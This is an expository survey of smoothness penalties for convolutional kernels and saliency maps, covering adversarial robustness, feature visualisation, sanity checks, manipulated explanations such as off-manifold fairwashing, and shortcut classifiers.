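A convolution multiplies the spectrum of its input by the spectrum of its kernel, so a smooth kernel in the first layer passes on little of an image's fine detail. On the backward pass, the first layer convolves the gradients at its outputs with its flipped kernels and sums the results to get the input gradient. Smooth first-layer kernels therefore also blur the saliency map slightly.

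Most kernels are too small for much blurring. For a 3 × 3 kernel, we can split each penalty into separate contributions from nine patterns if we copy the outer weights beyond the border. Each pattern combines one of three profiles across the kernel with one of the same three down it. The table gives the Laplacian penalty and then the biharmonic penalty for each pattern at equal power.

| | Even (1, 1, 1) | Sloping (1, 0, −1) | Alternating (1, −2, 1) |
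|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 9 |
| Sloping | 1 / 1 | 2 / 4 | 4 / 16 |
| Alternating | 3 / 9 | 4 / 16 | 6 / 36 |

The Laplacian penalty is 6 times as large for a kernel's fastest-varying pattern as for its gentlest slope, and the biharmonic penalty is 36 times as large. On a large grid, these ratios are much higher, at 208 and 43,000. Only a uniform kernel, which averages its inputs, has no penalty. Even a simple edge detector is penalized, because its weights are constant in one direction but slope in the other.

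Interest in smooth kernels grew out of adversarial training. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020; a different group from the Wang and colleagues who penalised the largest curvature) compared the first layers of an ordinary and an adversarially trained network and found that the adversarially trained network had smoother kernels. They then tried smoothing the kernels directly, without retraining, by adding to each weight ρ times the sum of its eight neighbours.

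The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. FGSM is a single-step attack on the prediction, and PGD is a stronger attack that takes many steps. The numbers in brackets are the largest change to any pixel value, as a fraction of the pixel range.

| Network | No attack | FGSM (0.03) | PGD (0.03) | PGD (0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, ρ = 1 | 63.1% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
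| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 43.5% | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, ρ = 1 | 63.8% | 35.6% | 33.7% | 13.1% |

Smoothing lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by more than 22 points, and under PGD the network still scored below the 10 per cent expected from random guessing. The adversarially trained network did worse with smoothing at the attack strength used in its training and better only at a much larger one. The test also changes the scale of the kernels along with their smoothness. With ρ = 1, the weights of a uniform kernel become nine times as large, while those of a checkerboard kernel keep their size apart from effects at the border.

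Training with a smoothness penalty ought to work better than altering kernels after training, because the rest of the network can adapt. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) state their claim in their title, *Smooth Kernels Improve Adversarial Robustness and Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*. The first author is more cautious in a later blog post, Wang (2020), *High-frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks*, which shares its title with the study of high-frequency components. Wang reports that the group had also tried penalising differences between adjacent kernel values during training, and that all of their smoothing methods brought only marginal gains in robustness. Wang concludes that robust networks tend to have smooth kernels but that smooth kernels don't make a network robust.

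Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization*, got better results. They write each kernel as a weighted sum of cosine patterns, which for a 3 × 3 kernel are the nine patterns in the table of costs. Training penalises the weights of the highest-frequency patterns. It also penalises patterns just above the uniform one in frequency if their weights exceed its weight. By default the penalty covers only the first third of the network, where they found that adversarial training shifts kernels towards low frequencies. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy before and after, averaged over five runs. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, which here can change each pixel value by at most one grey level.

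| Network | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 91.3% → 90.5% | 10.8% → 29.1% |
| ResNet-9 | 94.3% → 93.1% | 37.5% → 44.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 90.4% → 89.2% | 45.5% → 53.5% |

Rewriting the kernels without the penalty had little effect on ResNet-20 (12.0 per cent under attack) and slightly hurt the other two networks, so the gains come from the penalty. The gains were much smaller on Tiny ImageNet, where accuracy under attack rose only from 9.6 to 10.4 per cent. An attack limited to one grey level is also weak, since the usual limit for CIFAR-10 is eight. Lukasik and colleagues therefore present the penalty as a complement to adversarial training.

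Two other studies help show what a kernel penalty adds to ordinary weight decay. Feinman and Lake (2019), in *Learning a smooth kernel regularizer for convolutional neural networks*, used a penalty that encourages neighbouring kernel weights to be similar, with the aim of helping networks learn from fewer examples. It did better than weight decay. Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, argues that weight decay is a low-pass filter. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, high-frequency energy in the kernels grew to 5.5 times its starting value without weight decay and to 2.4 times with it.

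Lu's measure can't establish a preference for low frequencies, because it compares high-frequency energy only with its own starting value. Kernels that shrank evenly at all frequencies would also score well. Weight decay penalizes all spatial frequencies equally, so any preference would have to come from how the penalty interacts with the training data.

### How later layers can undo a kernel penalty

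A network can lower a kernel penalty without smoothing anything. Halving every weight in a kernel divides both the Laplacian and biharmonic penalties by four. If the kernel's biases are also halved, a ReLU follows, and the next layer doubles its weights, the network computes the same function as before. Batch normalisation makes this easier because it rescales each channel automatically. Penalising the kernel's roughness divided by its power would prevent this.

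Later layers can also restore frequencies that an earlier layer has weakened. For example, the one-dimensional smoothing kernel (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) leaves a constant signal unchanged and halves a wave with a period of 4 pixels. The sharpening kernel (−0.5, 2, −0.5) also leaves a constant signal unchanged, but doubles that wave. Applied in sequence with nothing between them, the two convolutions pass both signals at full strength. A wave with a period of 3 pixels keeps 0.63 of its original size, compared with 0.25 after smoothing alone. Only the alternating pattern +1, −1 cannot be restored, because the smoothing kernel reduces it to zero.

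A penalty rarely drives a frequency to exactly zero, so a later layer can nearly always amplify what remains. Lukasik and colleagues found signs of this in ResNet-20. Feature maps in the penalised layers shifted clearly towards low frequencies, while those in the deeper, unpenalised layers appeared to shift slightly towards high ones. This compensation was only partial, since the network still became more robust. Penalising every convolutional layer would make compensation harder, but the fully connected layers and pooling operations would remain unconstrained.

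A saliency map depends on every layer of the network, so a sharpening layer that restores detail removed by earlier smoothing also restores high frequencies in the gradient. To check whether a kernel penalty has worked, developers should therefore measure the spectrum of the input gradient as well as that of the kernels.

### Smoothing feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues smooth a network's intermediate feature maps instead of its weights, and combine this with adversarial training. They insert a block that blurs each channel with a Gaussian filter G, mixes the blurred channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original feature map A:

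A + Conv(G(A))

Conv is a 1 × 1 convolution, which combines channels at each position without using neighbouring positions. The blur has a similar effect to the Laplacian penalty, because many small steps of gradient descent on that penalty give a Gaussian blur of the array.

The block adds the blurred map to the original, so high frequencies remain. For a single channel with mixing weight c, the block multiplies a wave of frequency ω by about 1 + c exp(−σ²ω²/2), where σ is the width of the blur. This leaves very high-frequency waves nearly unchanged. A positive c smooths the map by strengthening low-frequency waves relative to high-frequency ones, while a negative c sharpens it by weakening the low-frequency waves. The network learns the sign of c during training, so the block may or may not smooth the map.

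The experiments compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the smoothing block placed after the first convolutional or residual block. One of the measures, relative output stability, is the relative change in the saliency map divided by the change in the network's class scores. Lower is better, because a high value means the map changes a lot while the class scores barely change, which is what an attacker wants. The table gives the scores for input gradients.

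| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Imagenette, output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

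Adversarial training worsened output stability. Smoothing partly reversed this, though the effect was negligible on CIFAR-10, and output stability remained worse than with ordinary training on all three datasets. Part of the worsening may come from the measure, which divides by the change in the model's output. Adversarial training makes class scores respond less to small input changes, and dividing by a smaller number raises the result even if the map is no less stable.

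Adversarial training made the maps more stable under random noise, as measured by SSIM between maps with and without noise, and smoothing increased their stability further, most of all on Imagenette. A network that responds less to high spatial frequencies should do well on this test, since most of the noise power is at those frequencies. Bhusal and colleagues did not run a targeted attack on the maps.

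The choice of filter mattered about as much as the decision to smooth. On Imagenette, replacing the Gaussian filter with a mean filter gave an output stability of 2.52, and replacing it with a median filter gave 2.55, both better than ordinary training. On Fashion-MNIST, only the median filter did better than ordinary training, with 10.01. Placing the Gaussian block deeper in a CIFAR-10 network made output stability slightly worse.

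Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps to 65 graduate students with computer vision experience, who rated from 1 to 5 how far each map gave them enough information to understand the decision. Maps from ordinary training averaged 2.08, those from adversarial training 2.99, and those from the smoothed version 3.33. The students' trust in the classification was nearly the same for the last two, at 3.08 and 3.14. When shown three maps side by side, 58 per cent chose the smoothed one as the most comprehensible. These ratings measure how clear the maps look to people. Removing the highest-scoring pixels tests faithfulness more directly. On that test, smoothing raised the input gradient's score from 0.13 to 0.19 on Imagenette but lowered that of Integrated Gradients from 0.40 to 0.38.

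### Images that visualise a network

Smoothness penalties have a longer history in feature visualisation, where a program adjusts an image step by step until it strongly activates some part of a network. A variant called feature inversion searches for an image that produces the same internal activations as a given photograph. Both methods follow the input gradient, whose high frequencies build up in the image as speckle.

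*Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks* (Baust, Ludwig et al., 2018) shows how several common remedies are related. Blurring the image with a Gaussian after every step has the same effect as adding the Laplacian penalty to the objective. Each small step of gradient descent on E₁ multiplies a wave by 1 − 2sλ, where s is the step size. After n steps the factor is close to exp(−2nsλ), which for low-frequency waves matches a Gaussian blur with variance 4ns.

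Their own proposal, the Sobolev filter, changes how the program measures the gradient. The usual dot product of two images ignores where the pixels are. Baust and colleagues add γ times the dot product of the images' spatial slopes, so that rough images count as longer. The steepest direction by this new measure is the ordinary gradient ∇D after a filter:

(Id − γΔ)⁻¹ ∇D

Here D is the quantity to minimise and Id leaves an image unchanged. The Sobolev filter multiplies each wave by 1/(1 + γλ), as the Laplacian penalty does when balanced against closeness to a given array. It weakens high frequencies less than a Gaussian does. If the two filters agree on slow waves, a wave that the Gaussian cuts to 2 per cent of its amplitude keeps 20 per cent with the Sobolev filter, so Baust and colleagues got crisper images with it.

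How often the program applies the filter also matters. Filtering only the gradient smooths each update once, while filtering the whole image at every step smooths early updates repeatedly. To compare these options, Baust and colleagues reconstructed 1,000 ImageNet photographs from one network's internal activations and classified the results with a second network.

| Smoothing | VGG19 images, classified by DenseNet121 | DenseNet121 images, classified by VGG19 |
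|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 44.0% | 5.9% |
| Sobolev filter on the gradient | 43.5% | 4.5% |
| Sobolev filter on gradient and image | 13.8% | 10.4% |

Total variation sums the magnitudes of the slopes without squaring them, so it penalizes sharp edges less. The heavier smoothing cut the success rate by more than two thirds for VGG19 but more than doubled it for DenseNet121, so no single amount of smoothing suits every network. Baust and colleagues leave higher-order Sobolev filters to future work. The biharmonic counterpart would multiply each wave by 1/(1 + γλ²).

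Smoothing is less risky when optimising an image than when training a classifier, because the classifier doesn't change. The smoothed images can also reveal faults in the classifier. When Baust and colleagues optimised an image for the class "king crab", the versions with repeated smoothing contained people holding the crab, reflecting a bias in the ImageNet photographs. But these images show what a network responds to in general, not why it classified a particular photograph as it did.

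### The loss of real detail

A penalty on high frequencies penalizes both noise and the fine detail that identifies an object. FORGrad avoids this problem because it filters only the finished saliency map, whereas a penalty during training changes which details the classifier can use.

In Lukasik and colleagues' tests of ConvNeXt-Tiny on ImageNet, the kernel penalty lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 81.3 to 79.3 per cent. Accuracy on images reduced to their edges dropped from 48.1 to 38.8 per cent, while accuracy on silhouettes rose from 62.5 to 65.6 per cent. The network had come to rely more on overall shape and less on lines. Under a PGD attack with a limit of one grey level, accuracy rose only from 3.9 to 4.2 per cent.

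Object detectors need fine detail even more because they have to find small objects. Wang and colleagues removed high frequencies from the 5,000 validation images of COCO, a standard detection dataset, and ran an unmodified RetinaNet detector on them. Its mean average precision, a score that penalises both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 35.6 to 27.5 per cent. But in 1,684 images, the detector recognised some objects better without the high frequencies, and people could not see why.

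Robustness can suffer as well. *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) cites earlier work arguing that discarding high frequencies altogether harms robustness. In that paper's tests, an existing adversarial training method made a network more robust to high-frequency changes but less robust to low-frequency ones. Lu found that the network with weight decay was more than 6 per cent more accurate than its counterpart on blurred images but deteriorated faster under Gaussian noise.

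Smoothness may not be the right target for a saliency map. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that networks became more robust when training concentrated their input gradients on the edges in each image. Such a map has thin lines of high scores next to pixels with scores near zero, so both the Laplacian and biharmonic penalties would be large. A penalty that is weaker at edges in the image would fit this finding better than one that treats every pixel alike.

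## Misleading explanations that smoothness does not prevent

A saliency map can be smooth and stable because it hardly depends on the network. It can also show patterns that don't affect the prediction, or accurately describe a network that relies on the wrong part of the image.

### Maps that survive random weights

A map that explains a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down to the input or one layer at a time, and compares maps of the same image before and after. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

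They ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, and both tests on small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from both methods stayed almost the same no matter how many layers had random weights.

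The outline of a bird remained visible in Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input maps after Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of Inception v3. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the rank correlation for signed scores dropped to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map even if the gradient is random. On a handwritten digit with a black background, for example, every background pixel scores zero whatever the network has learned.

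Convolution alone can also make a saliency map show edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional layer, followed by ReLUs whose outputs are summed. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. In an even region they are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and so does the gradient. The gradient map therefore shows the picture's edges even when the kernel is random. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced images strikingly similar to the Guided Backpropagation maps.

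Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the problem was more widespread. They tested eight methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules, including layer-wise relevance propagation and Pattern Attribution. Only DeepLIFT depended properly on the later layers.

In methods that pass back only positive contributions, each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices sends every starting vector in nearly the same direction. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 70 per cent of its score to one unit below and 30 per cent to the other. The table shows the scores for two classes as they pass down through the layers.

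| Layers passed | Scores for class A | Scores for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.30, 0.70) |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.58) |
| 10 | (0.50005, 0.49995) | (0.49995, 0.50005) |

After ten layers the two maps are practically identical. Sixt and colleagues show the same effect on a real photograph, where VGG-16's relevance maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" are almost indistinguishable.

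Stability may not be a reliable measure of an explanation's quality. In the CIFAR-10 noise tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, layer-wise relevance propagation and Guided Backpropagation were the most stable methods on the untreated network, but part of their stability may come from ignoring much of the network.

### Objections to the weight test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result depends on the images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one could both reasonably highlight it. They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map is known and differs from what a random network would highlight. In one task, each picture contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object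 for each network, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. The input gradient did equally well.

These results are compatible with those of Sixt and colleagues, because training on a new task can change the early layers as well as the late ones. The results do show that Guided Backpropagation carries some information about what a network has learned. But the evidence is mostly example pictures, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that even a carefully designed test may be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones.

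*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) objects to using the weight randomization test to rank methods. The correlation term in SSIM is close to zero if either map is pure noise, so a random map gets an almost perfect score while explaining nothing. The noise in input gradients lowers their similarity scores in the same way. A smoothed map could therefore do worse than the noisy map it came from, even if both depend equally on the weights.

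Their second objection is that randomising weights doesn't erase everything. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can make the patch matter, so a good map should leave it blank both before and after the later layers are randomised. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Randomising one late layer of a ResNet-34 left its class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should also stay similar.

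The two kinds of test also rank methods differently. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation found influential regions much better than the input gradient or Integrated Gradients. This result favours those methods, but ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, and a map that outlines this object will do well whichever class it is supposed to explain. Binder and colleagues accept the weight test as a pass-or-fail check, which seems right, because a map that stays the same when the output layer is random can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

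Researchers still use the test in this limited role. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version that reduces the influence of noise by sampling and another that avoids similarity scores. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges its critics. When *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) ran the test on a ResNet34, maps from a fully randomized network did slightly better than random noise on a deletion test, so the architecture alone accounts for some of a map's apparent accuracy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that a method can pass both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests and still have no practical use.

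### Adding the same function to every class score

The input gradient passes the weight test, but it can still display a pattern that is irrelevant to the prediction. With two classes, A and B, softmax gives

p_A = exp(S_A) / (exp(S_A) + exp(S_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(S_B − S_A))

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the class scores. Adding any function q(x) to every score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds ∇q to every score's gradient, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. The table shows this for a two-pixel image with both pixels at 0.5 and q(x) = 5x₂.

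| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| S_A | 2x₁ | 2x₁ + 5x₂ |
| S_B | 0 | 5x₂ |
| Values of the two scores | 1 and 0 | 3.5 and 2.5 |
| Probability of A | 73% | 73% |
| Gradient of S_A | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |
| Gradient of log p_A | (0.54, 0) | (0.54, 0) |

Pixel 2 does not affect either model's prediction, yet it gets the highest score in the altered model. No smoothness penalty would prevent this, because the added function is linear, so its Hessian is zero and the false map is the same at every image. In a larger image, ∇q could also vary gradually across pixels, which would keep its Laplacian or biharmonic penalty low.

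*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the trick on VGG19, using Grad-CAM to locate a football in a photograph. After the alteration, the heatmap computed from the raw class score highlighted the upper left corner. The probabilities and the heatmap computed from them did not change.

Explaining the probability, or the difference between two class scores, avoids the problem, but gradients taken after softmax have other weaknesses. Srinivas and Fleuret show that a faint, fast ripple in the training loss, like the one in the two-pixel sine model, can greatly change the loss gradient. Curvature penalties do act on such ripples. The loss gradient also shrinks almost to zero when the network is confident, so small errors can dominate the map.

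### Why score gradients look meaningful anyway

The score gradients of ordinary networks often highlight the object, even though they could look like anything if training leaves q free. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because each class score also acts as a rough model of what images of that class look like. If exp(S_c(x)) is proportional to how common image x is among images of class c, the gradient of S_c points towards more typical members of the class.

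They tested this with 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100. They trained one network with score matching, a technique from generative modelling that makes the network's class scores fit the distribution of real images better, and another with a reversed version that makes the fit worse. They then built images by following each network's score gradient and asked a separate classifier to identify them.

| Training | Accuracy on real images | Built images identified correctly |
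|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The gradient maps improved or worsened in the same way. When Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels that each map ranked least important, the networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty kept their accuracy best. The gradient penalty, which other researchers use to smooth networks, did as well as score matching, which was designed to model images.

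The cleaner maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks are harder to interpret because they also identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradient did. They therefore probably reflect something about the pictures. Such maps may be useful for finding the object, but they are weaker evidence of how a particular network reached its decision. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using score gradients to explain classifiers or, failing that, recommend using them only on networks trained in one of these two ways.

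### Directions in which real images do not vary

Even if the outputs are fixed exactly, the explanation can still vary in another way. Nearly every possible array of pixel values looks like static. Researchers commonly assume that real images lie on or near a surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Moving along this surface turns one realistic image into another, for example by tilting a digit slightly, while moving at right angles to it produces an unrealistic image.

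Training and test images show only how a classifier behaves on this surface. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any classifier and any choice of target maps, another classifier exists that gives the same output for every image on the surface but has gradient maps close to the targets. If the surface has d dimensions and images have D pixel values, the mean squared error between the maps and their targets is at most d/D, with all map scores scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The bound depends on d because only the d slopes along the surface must stay the same, while the other D − d can take any value.

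Their simplest example is a bank's loan model with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third input, the tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The expression 0.4 × income − tax is then zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision. The gradient changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and the model now appears to ignore gender. This model is also linear, so its false explanation stays exactly the same when the inputs change.

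Anders and colleagues trained copies of image classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to match the originals' outputs while producing saliency maps in the shape of the number 42. On test images, the maps had an SSIM of about 0.8 with the target, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. A single altered network produced misleading maps for the input gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients.

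### Projecting the map onto the data

The defence is to keep only the part of the map that lies along the surface. In the loan example, real applicants can vary in gender, and in income and tax together. Projecting either gradient onto these two directions gives the same result, about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03), in which gender is again the most important input.

With images, the surface must first be estimated. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat patch through each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 had too few similar images for this, so they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a short code and reconstructs them. They estimated the surface from the directions in which the reconstructions change as the code varies. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs, and Anders and colleagues describe ImageNet as computationally demanding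 and challenging.

The projected maps of the original and altered networks looked very similar. Training networks specifically to manipulate the projected maps was much less successful. Projection also removed a lot of noise, which Anders and colleagues attribute to the slopes that training leaves undetermined. These slopes are another possible source of speckle, besides ReLU kinks and downsampling.

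Projection makes the saliency map less faithful to the network, because it removes slopes that the network really has and that an attacker can exploit. It also doesn't solve the softmax problem. If real images vary in both pixels of the two-class example, the false map (2, 5) lies along the surface, so projection leaves it unchanged.

### The manifold hypothesis

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022), Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues propose that a gradient map is more meaningful the more closely it lies along the data surface. They score a map by dividing the length of its projection onto the surface by the length of the whole map. A score of 1 means the map lies entirely along the surface. A random map scores about √(d/D), where d is the number of dimensions of the surface and D is the number of pixels. For their 32 × 32 digit images, d is 10 and D is 1,024,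 so a random map scores about 0.1.

To know the surface exactly, they generated these digits with an autoencoder and trained classifiers on them. The average scores were as follows.

| Map | Fraction along the surface |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.10 |
| Input gradient, ordinary training | 0.31 |
| Gradient × Input, ordinary training | 0.40 |
| Input gradient, adversarial training | 0.68 |

These are fractions of the gradient's length, so they must be squared to give shares that add up to the whole. Squaring 0.31 gives about 0.10, which leaves roughly 90 per cent of the gradient's squared length at right angles to the surface. For the adversarially trained network, that share is still about half.

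Across six datasets, including chest X-rays and retinal photographs, the input gradient scored above chance but below Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and SmoothGrad. Bordt and colleagues state this for every dataset, but elsewhere in the paper they say that SmoothGrad didn't improve on the gradient for the small digits. Adversarial training raised the score on all four datasets for which they report its effect.

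They also asked people to compare maps without telling them what the pictures were. On CIFAR-10, participants judged that Gradient × Input highlighted the object better in 217 of 300 comparisons and preferred the input gradient in 36. The average fraction of the map along the surface was 0.43 for Gradient × Input and 0.27 for the input gradient. When shown the two parts of a digit's map separately, participants called the part along the surface more structured in 580 of 600 cases and never chose the other part.

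This is good evidence that the maps look structured but weaker evidence that they explain the network, because any direction along the surface looks structured, including a random one unrelated to the network. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge this and treat alignment as necessary but not sufficient, with the tests of Adebayo and colleagues as a separate requirement. In the later workshop version, they narrowed their main claim from maps being "structured and explanatory" to their being "perceptually-aligned", meaning that people can recognise something in them. The autoencoder may also favour smooth maps, since autoencoders tend to lose fine detail and a surface estimated from blurry images has few directions that contain it.

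High accuracy doesn't guarantee alignment either. Bordt and colleagues prove that a classifier can label every test image correctly while its gradient lies along the surface for about half of the images and at right angles to it for the other half. In their digit experiments, alignment rose early in training and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely, but adversarial training prevented the decline.

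### Recognisable gradients in robust classifiers

Without smoothing, feature visualisation normally fills an image with speckle, but earlier researchers had noticed that with an adversarially trained network the image came to resemble the chosen class. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) asked whether this effect required adversarial training.

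They used randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its predictions over many noisy copies of the image. Their network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added noise. At each step they averaged the gradient of the target score over 20 noisy copies with σ = 0.5, which is the SmoothGrad formula. The resulting images resembled the target classes but often lacked overall coherence. One picture of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes. The images tended to show a single object when σ was larger, and scattered parts of the object when it was smaller.

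The noise is also part of the classifier here, so the averaged gradient comes much closer to describing the model in use than SmoothGrad does on an ordinary network, where the explanation gap can be large. But the evidence is a set of pictures made by moving each image a long way, up to a distance of 40 with pixel values between 0 and 1. The pictures show that a robust classifier has learned what a class looks like in general, but they don't test whether the gradient at one photograph explains that photograph's classification. Srinivas and Fleuret raise the same difficulty.

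### Smooth shortcuts

Even a completely faithful map can reassure people when it shouldn't. Suppose a classifier separates ducks from hens by the average blueness of the upper half of a 224 × 224 photograph, because most of the ducks in its training set were on water. Its duck score is k times that average. The gradient of this score is k/25,088 for the blue value of each pixel in the upper half and zero for every other input value.

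The score is linear, so no change to the image can alter this map. The map is rough only along the line across its middle, and its Laplacian penalty is about 900 times smaller than that of a checkerboard with the same total power. The other checks don't remove the background either. Randomising the weights would change the map, the difference between the duck and hen scores still depends on blueness, and projection keeps the pattern because the backgrounds of real photographs vary in colour.

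A smoothness penalty may even favour the shortcut. The squared length of the duck score's gradient is k²/25,088. If the score depended equally strongly on the average value of a 500-pixel patch, such as the bird's beak, the squared length would be k²/500, about 50 times as large. The penalty is therefore much lower when the score depends on the whole background than when it depends on a small part of the animal.

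In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to use such a shortcut. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted it before seeing any explanations, and 3 did after seeing maps that highlighted the snow. The maps came from a method that hides parts of the image, and the classifier used features from a pretrained network, so its input gradient was not necessarily smooth. But a broad light area is a low-frequency cue, so a penalty on high frequencies would not remove it.

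The students could spot the problem because snow is easy to see and isn't part of a wolf. A heatmap of the duck classifier would show that the upper half of the picture matters, but not that its colour does, especially if the software keeps only the largest value across the three colour channels. A developer would have to test for this by changing the background's colour, leaving the bird alone, and seeing whether the prediction changes. Removing the shortcut requires different training photographs, with ducks on grass and hens near water.
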